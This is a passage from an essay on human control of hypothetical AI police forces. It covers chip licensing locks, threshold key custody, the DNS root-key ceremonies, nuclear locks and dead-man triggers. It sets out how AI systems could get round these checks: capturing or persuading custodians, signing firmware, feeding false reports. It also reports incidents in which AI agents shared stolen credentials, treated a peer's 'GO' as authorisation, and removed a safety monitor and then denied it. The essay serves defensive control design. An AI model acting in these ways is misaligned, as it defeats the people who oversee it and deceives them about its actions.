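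How well these defences hold depends on the opponent. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips undetected, and treats a government unlocking chips openly as the more ambitious case. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't care who knows.

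AI police in revolt against the minister would spend heavily and have no reason to hide. They would own the chips and guard the buildings, so surprise inspections would not threaten them. The only remaining protection would be the labour needed to unlock each chip. If a skilled team needed one week per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 190 team-years, which is plenty of time for a human government to respond. But this estimate assumes human teams. AI systems that could automate the work might do it much faster, though nobody can say by how much.

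### Firmware and sealed enclosures

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a simpler version of the lock that wouldn't need new chips. It would be added through firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than that of the last licence it used.

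Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and that, in the best case, the lock could reach new and existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Nvidia did something harder in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, because that restriction had to distinguish mining from other work, while a licence check only has to count.

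The firmware version is weaker because an attacker has to tamper with far fewer places, so somebody with the right equipment and physical access might defeat it. It also depends on the manufacturer's own key, because the chip will run any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If AI systems managed the chip company, as they manage the freight company, they could sign an update that removes the lock, and the minister's private key would be useless. The 2025 design puts the check in the wiring, so an update can't remove it.

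O'Gara and colleagues describe the firmware version as one way to implement offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only while it holds a licence. They say any such scheme needs licences, a meter and a throttling action, which is what the chip does when the licence runs out. The meter could count energy use, or data moved to and from memory, instead of clock cycles. Unlike a substation breaker, the throttling action could slow the chip without stopping it, so a minister could cut the police systems to a tenth of their speed as a warning.

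The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues described in 2024. It places each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, trusted processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can block anything that breaks its rules. If sensors detect somebody opening the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by setting thousands of one-time switches.

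Companies such as IBM already sell sealed enclosures for chips that handle cryptographic keys, but AI chips run much hotter. Petrie and colleagues calculate that conducting 700 watts of heat from a typical AI chip through a copper wall two centimetres thick would make the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They regard that as workable but think real designs need more analysis. They also say it is unclear whether a government could break into the best enclosures.

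| Design | Security | Readiness | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (Petrie, 2024) | Good against copied or forged licences, weak against physical attack | Perhaps a year of work on chips with common security features | Whether a chip runs, and for how many cycles |
| Offline licensing in general (O'Gara and colleagues) | Depends on meters, memory and throttling that resist tampering | Early research, with commercial relatives on sale | Whether a chip runs and how fast, by any quantity it can meter |
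| Embedded blocks (Petrie, 2025) | Thousands of separate circuits to defeat on every chip | Needs a new generation of chips | Whether a chip runs, with finer control as a later extension |
| flexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | Sealed enclosure that disables the chip, untested against governments | Several years of research and development | Size of training runs, required safety tests, who can use a model, and whether a chip has a valid licence |

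FlexHEG can enforce many more rules than the others, but one of its safeguards would weaken the minister's control. The trusted processor could stop working unless it received a rule update every three months or so. Petrie and colleagues worry that whoever signs the updates might use this to impose ever harsher rules. To protect owners, they suggest letting every chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. The minister could then never stop the police completely, because their chips could go on running in small groups. Small groups may be enough to run the police's AI, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

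Most of these proposals target training or smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), includes offline licensing in a plan to halt large training runs, but acknowledges that not all the mechanisms requiring new hardware are ready to deploy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables a chip in an unauthorised area, which it presents as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. Disabling half the smuggled chips would be a real success for export control, but an AI police force that lost half its chips could still operate.

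### What companies and Congress had done by December 2026

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as an existing commercial licence lock, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of processors they already have. In 2024 a group was building a flexHEG prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. It was meant to give other researchers a starting point and would not have the full security of the design. Neither is close to an AI chip that a government can stop by withholding a signature.

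The nearest thing in US law is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to curb the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. That article says the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes location verification as a requirement.

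*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The bill's definition of this mechanism includes periodic audits at the customer's site, so a company might comply without changing the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill doesn't make these audits random, which would let a smuggler hide evidence before the inspectors came.

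The toughest option under the bill is a location check over the network. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. He said they never put this in writing.

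By early December the bill had not become law, but its prospects were good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

On 30 November, Nvidia had already announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and lets Nvidia verify their identity and location during US government inspections, but Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses to use it (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with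 new strict guidelines attached*).

None of this is a lever over AI enforcers. A location check only shows where a chip is, and someone else must then act on that information. The AI police could also stop answering the checks. The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not apply to those in an American police force's own data centres.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes putting an off switch in the hardware. Reber, writing for the company in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls, and a built-in switch would let an attacker disable them from a single point. He compares such a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. He accepts software that users choose and control, such as a phone's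 remote wipe.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber argues that the government's access undermined trust in the whole system.

The proposals for locked chips address some of these problems. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source, so that owners and foreign governments can check it for hidden functions. They also would not let it send information out without the owner's permission. Petrie's embedded blocks have no "off" command for a hacker to send. To disable a hospital's scanners, an attacker would have to keep licences from reaching them until their allowance ran out, which would give the hospital some time to notice. Separate keys for each batch would limit the damage from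 any one theft, and a quorum would prevent any single company or official from granting or withholding approval.

The thousands of blocks do little to answer Reber's worry that somebody could shut chips down. They remove the single point of failure for somebody trying to unlock a chip, but an attacker who wants to shut chips down would mainly target the authoriser's key, which the blocks don't protect. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Backups make this less likely, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key.

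Reber's objection is strongest for ordinary commercial chips, whose owners gain little from the lock and bear the risk. With AI enforcers, humans want a point of failure, because they couldn't control a police system that no single action could stop. The scanners are still a problem, because if the police and the hospitals use the same kind of chip under the same key, the minister can't stop one without stopping the other. Batch keys could separate them if somebody keeps an accurate record of which chips went where and nobody moves the chips afterwards.

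### Who signs

Petrie's 2025 design specifies how a chip recognises an approval, but not who should give it or how they should decide. Petrie suggests only that the authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries under an agreement. O'Gara and colleagues also regard issuing licences as mainly a policy question. Petrie goes slightly further in the 2024 firmware paper, arguing that chip makers probably shouldn't decide whether to grant licences, because refusing one would be bad publicity for them, though their servers could deliver licences that others had approved.

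The number of signatures makes the gap more serious. On the assumptions in Petrie's footnote, a million chips would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. No minister could sign those by hand. A person might decide once a week that the police may keep running, but a computer would have to apply the key to each number, and it would continue until somebody told it to stop. If AI systems ran that computer, they could keep licensing the police after the minister had said no, and the chips would accept every signature as genuine.

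## Who holds the keys

If the interior minister alone holds the key that licenses the police's chips, AI police trying to keep running have only one person to bribe, threaten, deceive or rob. Giving copies to six colleagues would make this worse, since a thief could use any of the seven copies. The minister needs to divide the key into shares so that it works only when several are combined. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for this, called secret sharing, in 1979.

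### A key as a point on a line

Two points determine a straight line, but one point doesn't. Suppose the key is the number 7. The minister draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and picks its slope at random, say 4:

y = 7 + 4x

The line's height is 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2 and 19 at x = 3. The minister gives each of three custodians one of these points as a share, then destroys the original key.

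The first and third custodians can recover the key together. Their heights differ by 8 over a distance of 2, so the line has a slope of 4. Moving back one step from the first custodian's height of 11 gives 7, which is the key. The first custodian alone knows only that the line has height 11 at x = 1. The line could still cross the vertical axis at 5, with a slope of 6, or at 10, with a slope of 1. Real systems use far longer numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, so every possible key fits a single share equally well. An AI enforcer that steals one share learns nothing about the key from it, however fast its computers are.

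This arrangement has a quorum of two out of three. A minister who wanted a quorum of three would hide the key on a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. For a quorum of five out of seven, the minister would use a curve with four random coefficients and hand out seven points on it.

The whole key is still exposed while the minister makes the shares and whenever the custodians combine them to sign something. Whoever runs the computer that assembles the key can keep a copy and sign without the custodians from then on, so dividing the key achieves very little if an AI system runs that computer.

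### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures solve this problem. Each custodian uses a share to make a partial signature, and a computer combines enough of these into one ordinary signature.

In a toy version, signing means multiplying the message's digest by the key. If the digest is 3 and the key is 7, the signature is 21. The first custodian multiplies the digest by a share and gets 3 × 11 = 33, and the third gets 3 × 19 = 57. These results lie on a new line, at x = 1 and x = 3. The line's slope is 12, so its value at x = 0 is 33 − 12 = 21, which is the right signature. Neither the custodians nor the computer ever handled the key itself.

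Anyone who saw this toy signature could divide 21 by 3 and find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an easy operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. The custodians can also create the key jointly from their own random numbers, so that no minister ever knows it. The chips need no changes, because the combined signature looks like one from a single signer.

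Petrie mentions another kind of quorum, multisignature, in which each custodian has a separate key and the machine checking the approval counts the valid signatures. This takes more checking than a threshold signature, but it shows who signed. A threshold signature usually doesn't, so a custodian who took a bribe to approve the police could later deny having signed.

Custodians can't personally sign 23,000 licences a second. Each could instead keep a sealed device that makes partial signatures automatically for a week, then stops until its owner enters a code. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that licence approvals could be automatic in normal conditions, with refusals for high-risk cases. Without the weekly stop, automatic approvals would continue until enough custodians intervened, turning the default-off switch into a command-off switch.

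### Five of seven

Suppose the quorum is 5 of 7, and the AI police have a 10% chance of capturing each custodian by bribery, threats or theft. Assume for now that capturing one custodian doesn't make capturing another more likely.

With a command-off switch, five of the seven custodians must sign the order to stop, so the police can block it by capturing three. The chances of exactly zero, one and two captures are 47.8%, 37.2% and 12.4%, so the chance of three or more is about 2.6%.

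With a default-off switch, five custodians must sign for the police to keep running. If the free custodians all refuse, the police need to capture five:

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

That is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,700. The default-off switch is therefore roughly 146 times harder to defeat by capturing custodians.

The drawback is false stops. A renewal round fails whenever three or more custodians are unreachable, for example because of illness or a delayed flight. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance of a failed round is 2.6%, the same as the chance of three captures. Over twelve monthly rounds, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.974¹², or about 27%.

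A different quorum changes the balance:

| Quorum | Captured custodians can keep the police running | One renewal round fails | At least one of twelve rounds fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.018% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% | 86% |

A city that could go a day without police might accept 5 of 7, while one that couldn't would probably prefer 4 of 7.

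The 0.018% figure also depends on every free custodian wanting to stop the police. In a real dispute, some might disagree. If two of the seven think a teachers' dividend isn't worth a shutdown, they will sign willingly, and the police need to capture only three of the other five. The chance of that is 0.86%, nearly fifty times as high.

### One persuader, seven custodians

The bigger problem is the assumption that each custodian would be captured independently of the others. If all seven live in the same city, the AI police could arrest them in one morning. A single persuader could also try to win over all of them at once.

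Suppose an AI system has a one in five chance of finding an argument that works on people in the custodians' position. If it finds one, each custodian gives way with probability one half, and otherwise none do. Each custodian's risk of capture is still 10%, but the chance that at least five give way rises from 0.018% to 4.5%, and the chance that at least three do rises from 2.6% to 15.5%. The default-off switch loses most of its advantage.

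AI systems are already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten policy questions and were paid to research them in advance. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

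Choosing custodians who differ from one another, the usual remedy for correlated risk, may help less than it seems to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

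Still, these participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. A custodian would know that a signature had consequences and would expect attempts at manipulation. The donation experiment comes closer because participants gave up real money, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than handing over control of a city. Conversations with AI raised giving to a charity by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers.

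AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. Monthly renewals make this less reassuring than it would be if the custodians made one decision that lasted for years, because an AI system would only need to persuade them on signing day and could repeat its argument the next month.

In the same experiments, AI that was limited to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's advantage seems to come largely from how many claims it can make in a short time. Custodians could therefore ban private conversations with AI systems, accept only short written submissions that all seven read, and meet in person to decide. These rules wouldn't help if the custodians relied on AI-run news services and telephone networks to learn about the outside world. An AI enforcer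 could then mislead all seven with the same false report, without arguing with anyone.

### The internet's root key

Human custodians have looked after the root key of the domain name system since 2010. The system originally had little protection against forged answers. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, in a chain that leads up to this single key. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the key's private half in sealed signing devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

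The *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the system, requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a signing device. They must come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, a company that helps run the root. Each site has its own seven officers. Another seven people hold shares needed to recover a backup, which makes 21 custodians in all, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

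IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that each officer looks after a key to a safe deposit box, which holds smart cards for the signing device. The officers don't carry shares of the root key. At a ceremony, they fetch their cards, activate the device and watch it sign. Everyone checks each step, and ICANN streams the event live.

Ceremonies usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The root key signs operational keys that last three months, and machines use those for everyday signing, so officers don't have to approve individual internet addresses. The minister's custodians could license the chips in the same way, by approving an operational key once a month. The chips would then have to recognise when that key had expired. This would require a change to Petrie's design, because its security blocks count operations instead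 of days.

Without fresh approval, the root's signatures would eventually expire, so the arrangement is in effect default-off. An accidental stop is very unlikely because a site needs only three of its seven officers. If each officer were unreachable 10% of the time, a site would fall short 0.018% of the time. IANA also calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of travel problems, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

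In the best-known failure, on 11 February 2020, staff doing routine maintenance couldn't open one of the safes the day before a ceremony in El Segundo. The custodians who had flown in could do nothing. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced that Saturday that workers had opened the safe after trying since Friday morning, and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony's new time was three days and three hours after the original one. Ceremonies sign keys for a later quarter, so there was time to absorb the delay. But all the officers at a site depend on the same safes, a risk the quorum calculation would have left out.

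The pandemic two months later had a greater effect on the custodians' independence. Four of them sent their safe deposit keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony would secure the root for nine months instead of three, and that the organisers had considered drilling out the deposit boxes. These were reasonable responses to closed borders, and nobody is known to have abused them. But outsiders had handed their keys to the organisation they were there to check, and for most of a year they could not have stopped anything by staying away. A city about to lose its police would be under much more pressure to make such exceptions.

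ICANN replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. ICANN originally planned to change it every three years, but says the pandemic and then an upgrade of the signing devices delayed this. The new key had been public since January 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the servers that check signatures automatically accept a new root key only if the old one has signed it and at least 30 days have passed, so an impostor would have to keep control for more than a month. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN completed the change as planned and is looking into reports that it affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

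The custodians of Petrie's chips couldn't replace a key like this, because the manufacturer wires the public half into the circuits, but they could replace the shares. When a custodian retired, the others could draw a line with a different slope through the same 7 and give out new points. Old shares wouldn't combine with new ones, so a thief with old shares would need a full quorum of them. If the whole key leaked, the only remedy would be new chips.

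### Locks inside nuclear weapons

The root key's custodians have mostly had to deal with faulty equipment and cancelled flights. Nuclear weapons have locks designed for a more hostile situation, in which someone without authority has physical possession of the weapon.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, after members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American warheads on allied aircraft, sometimes with only one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Early models resembled combination padlocks. Later ones stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts and sit deep inside the weapon, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart and risk ruining it to reach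 the lock.

A weapon's unlock code resembles a chip licence, but the weapon needs the code only when somebody prepares to use it. It then stays usable until somebody locks it again. AI police would need permission all the time, so their custodians would have many more chances to make a mistake.

People who operate a system may dislike a lock that could stop them from doing their job. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has disputed this. Britain's air force had nuclear bombs without coded locks until 1998, and crews armed them with a key like a bicycle lock's. In both cases, the worry was that a missing code might prevent a legitimate launch. A minister might similarly worry that a missing signature would leave a city without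 police.

A permissive action link, the lock on an American nuclear warhead, only has to hold until soldiers can take the warhead back from whoever stole it. With AI enforcers, there may be no soldiers to send, and a locked chip would then have to resist tampering for as long as the dispute lasted.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers on its territory. It also had time and skilled engineers, but Moscow kept the launch codes.

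Under an agreement signed in Minsk that month, Russia's president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use the weapons, which on paper was a 4-of-4 quorum. As far as is publicly known, nothing in the launch system enforced this, and Ukraine's say in the decision depended on Russia, which held the codes, keeping its promise.

Ukraine had more control over the hardware. During 1992 it claimed administrative control of the bases, and many of the officers swore loyalty to Kyiv. Ukrainian industry had built one of the two missile types and supplied guidance systems for the other. Its engineers might have been able to bypass Moscow's controls or take apart and rebuild the warheads. Estimates of how long this would have taken usually fell between several months and two years, but nobody can check them because Ukraine never made an all-out attempt.

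Ukraine had good reasons not to try to take control of the warheads. It was in an economic crisis, the United States and Russia were both pressing it to disarm, and it had no industry for making warheads or doing the regular maintenance they need. An attempt might also have provoked Russia. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for compensation that included fuel for its nuclear power stations. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain gave it written assurances about its borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

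Moscow's codes kept Ukraine from using the weapons immediately, and the delay gave other governments time to bargain. Possession was still valuable, since Ukraine obtained fuel, money and assurances for weapons it couldn't launch. Ukraine gave them up before anyone learned whether the codes could keep out a skilled owner indefinitely.

AI police would be in a stronger position than Ukraine in some ways, since they might not need foreign money and could get replacement chips without asking humans if AI systems ran the chip factories. But Ukraine's engineers could work while the missiles stayed locked, whereas the AI police's engineers would themselves run on licensed chips. If the licences expired, those engineers would stop before they could finish bypassing the lock. They would have to bypass it while humans were still renewing the licences, or find chips without locks. The custodians' best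 chance might therefore be to notice the work early and stop signing licences.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, despite the security assurances it gave when Ukraine agreed to surrender its nuclear warheads. By then Ukraine no longer had the warheads to bargain with. If AI enforcers asked custodians to hand over their key shares in return for a guarantee, the custodians would face a similar risk, because they would have no leverage left to enforce it.

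### Choosing the custodians

A quorum protects people only if some of the custodians want what those people want. The retired teachers want the custodians to shut down the police until the freight company pays its $400 million. A custodian from a hospital might refuse because a shutdown would endanger patients. If the company's AI managers had spent the dividend on free deliveries for everyone, a custodian elected by people who own no shares might side with the company.

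A default-off switch gives minorities more power than a command-off switch does. With a default-off switch and a quorum of 5 of 7, any three custodians can stop the police by withholding their signatures, so the teachers need three allies. With a command-off switch, they need five. The minorities who gain power also include property owners with a grievance and anyone who wants to blackmail the government. If one organisation appointed three custodians, it could switch off the police on its own. To prevent this, no organisation should appoint more than two, so at least four must share the seven seats. With only four organisations, any two could still switch off the police by acting together.

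The rule that the root key's custodians have no ties to its operators would be a sensible start. For AI police, it would exclude employees of the interior ministry, the chip manufacturer and the company that supplies the model. A national regulator would be quicker to set up than an international body, but making it the only custodian would create the same problem as giving the keys to a minister, because one government appoints and pays its staff.

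An international body would be harder to capture from inside one country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes and monitor how countries regulate the largest training runs. Countries that didn't comply would lose access to the most advanced chips. The proposal is about training rather than policing, but such an agency could hold one share of a key. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so a country that wanted one as a custodian would have to start long before its police were AI systems.

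Foreign custodians would be out of reach of the AI police, who could arrest or threaten everyone at home. If only two of the seven custodians were foreign, the police could capture the five at home and keep approving themselves. A third foreign seat would prevent that by leaving four at home, one too few to approve anything. But foreign custodians would answer to other governments, and three of them could shut down the country's police during a trade dispute by refusing to sign.

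Changing the quorum would not solve this problem, because any group of foreign custodians large enough to block a renewal that the police have extorted is also large enough to block one that the country's people want. A country could make a joint refusal less likely by choosing custodians from rival states, which would rarely agree to act together, but their rivalry could also prevent a refusal that the people living under the AI police needed.

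## Triggers that fire when humans fall silent

On a train with a dead-man switch, the driver holds down a spring-loaded handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the pressure stops. A default-off switch would similarly stop AI police even if they locked all seven custodians in a cellar, provided the custodians signed nothing.

The pedal detects only pressure, though. On 31 January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, apparently had a heart attack at the controls. The public inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal in place. The train took a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and derailed, killing him and six passengers. Many trains now also carry a vigilance device, which periodically sounds an alert and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button, something an unconscious driver can't do.

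Computers have a similar device called a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the machine when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter, so the machine restarts only if the software freezes. Engineers have to choose carefully which part of the software resets the counter, because if a small background routine does it, the main program can freeze without triggering a restart. The minister's custodians would make the same mistake if they let a computer renew the police's licences without anyone deciding to.

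### Withdrawing permission and retaliating

Train brakes and chip licences stop a machine from operating when humans fall silent. A trigger can also be set up to retaliate, for example by blowing up the freight company's warehouses if the custodians stop checking in.

A retaliation trigger is much easier to sabotage than an expiring licence, which works even if nothing on the human side survives, as long as the lock on the chip holds. The warehouses will blow up only if a detector, a communication link and the explosives all survive an attack by an opponent that has had time to plan.

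Mistaken retaliation is also harder to reverse than a mistaken shutdown. If a storm silences the custodians and the AI police shut down, a new licence restarts them, but nobody can restore a burnt warehouse. A designer would therefore want a retaliation trigger to wait through a long silence before firing, or to require a person to confirm that something is wrong. Either safeguard gives the AI police more opportunity to interfere.

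### How long to wait

Suppose the link between the custodians and the police's chips fails four times a year, and the outages last 12 hours on average. Suppose also that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. The chance that an outage outlasts a grace period of g hours is then e^(−g/12), where e is about 2.718. For a 24-hour grace period:

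4 × e^(−24/12) ≈ 0.54 false stops a year

That is about one every two years. Each extra 12 hours of grace divides the rate by 2.718.

| Grace period | Share of outages that outlast it | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 37% | 8 months |
| 24 hours | 14% | 2 years |
| 48 hours | 1.8% | 14 years |
| 72 hours | 0.25% | 100 years |

A city that needs its police would prefer a trigger that waits 72 hours, but that delay gives a hostile system three days to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less time. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with the others on 10 July. By 12 July, agents had administrator-level access or its equivalent across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

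One false stop a century is also probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the full 72 hours remain whenever the link fails. If the custodians renew only once a day, the latest approval may already be almost a day old, and the average time between false stops falls to about 32 years. Rare disasters also cause much longer outages. If one outage in twenty lasts five days on average, the police stop by mistake about every eight years. The jammed safe in El Segundo delayed the internet's root-key ceremony by 75 hours, which would have outlasted a 72-hour grace period.

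Adding a second link helps more than waiting longer. If two links fail independently, each at the rate above, they are rarely down together, and when they are, the outage lasts six hours on average. Even with a 24-hour grace period, a false stop would happen about once in 1,200 years. Petrie suggests satellites as one backup channel, but a courier would matter more here, since AI systems that ran both the cables and the satellites could cut both at once.

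The custodians could also stage the shutdown. Suppose the chips drop to a tenth of their speed after 24 hours of silence and stop after 72. A false slowdown would happen every two years and a false stop once a century. A hostile system would get the equivalent of 24 + 48 ÷ 10 = 28.8 hours of full-speed computing before the chips stopped, instead of 72. Chips like Petrie's would need a clock for this.

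### What an approval proves

A valid licence proves only that somebody used the key. The custodians need it to prove that a person approved it, was free to refuse, and knew what the police had been doing.

The random number in a chip's request shows that an approval is recent, much as that day's newspaper shows that a photograph of a hostage is recent. But a computer can sign the number as easily as a person can, so the signature doesn't prove that a person gave the approval. A video call wouldn't prove it either. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked his colleagues. Meeting in person, as the root key's custodians normally do, is better evidence.

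AI agents may also treat a message as approval without checking whether it came from a person. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on the company's system, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the agents' message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that the paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

Custodians who are alive and free may still approve the police's licence because they believe a false report. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in the late 2000s, could record 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replay them to the operators during an attack, according to the security analyst Ralph Langner. Today's AI agents have interfered with monitoring too. An OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor in October 2026 and then wrongly denied it, according to The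 Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The custodians would therefore need people who visit police stations and report back face to face.

### Duress codes

Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. A custodian's signing device could have a similar duress code to enter if the AI police force the custodian to sign.

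The code would have to make the device produce a valid signature and separately alert the other custodians. If the signature were bad, the police would discover the trick as soon as they checked it, while they still held the custodian.

The device could hide the alert in the signature. The scheme in Petrie's main design uses a random number for each signature, and the device could choose this number so that the other custodians, who share a secret with it, would recognise a distress signal while everyone else would see an ordinary signature. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described hidden channels of this kind in the 1980s. The police would get one more licence period, and then the free custodians could refuse to sign again.

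A duress code works only if the captors can't tell it from the normal code. AI police that had watched a custodian's keypad for years would notice an unfamiliar code, so the custodians would need a new pair of codes for every renewal. They would also have to be brave enough to use the duress code, knowing that the police might later work out why the other custodians had stopped signing.

### Perimeter

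The Soviet Union built the best-known trigger based on human silence. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders.

Former Soviet officers have confirmed that Perimeter existed and have described its main parts. Command rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket passed a launch order to a missile.

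Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, said officials had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored light, radiation and ground shaking for signs of nuclear explosions, and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who decided whether to launch.

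Other sources disagree about the role of those officers. In interviews with an American defence contractor in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that would launch the missiles automatically. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but the military leadership had rejected it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, or whether Russia has changed the system since.

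General Viktor Yesin has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, according to the blog Russian Defense Policy. He added that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. AI enforcers planning to attack a retaliation trigger would likewise try to destroy both the weapons and the detector.

### Letters of last resort

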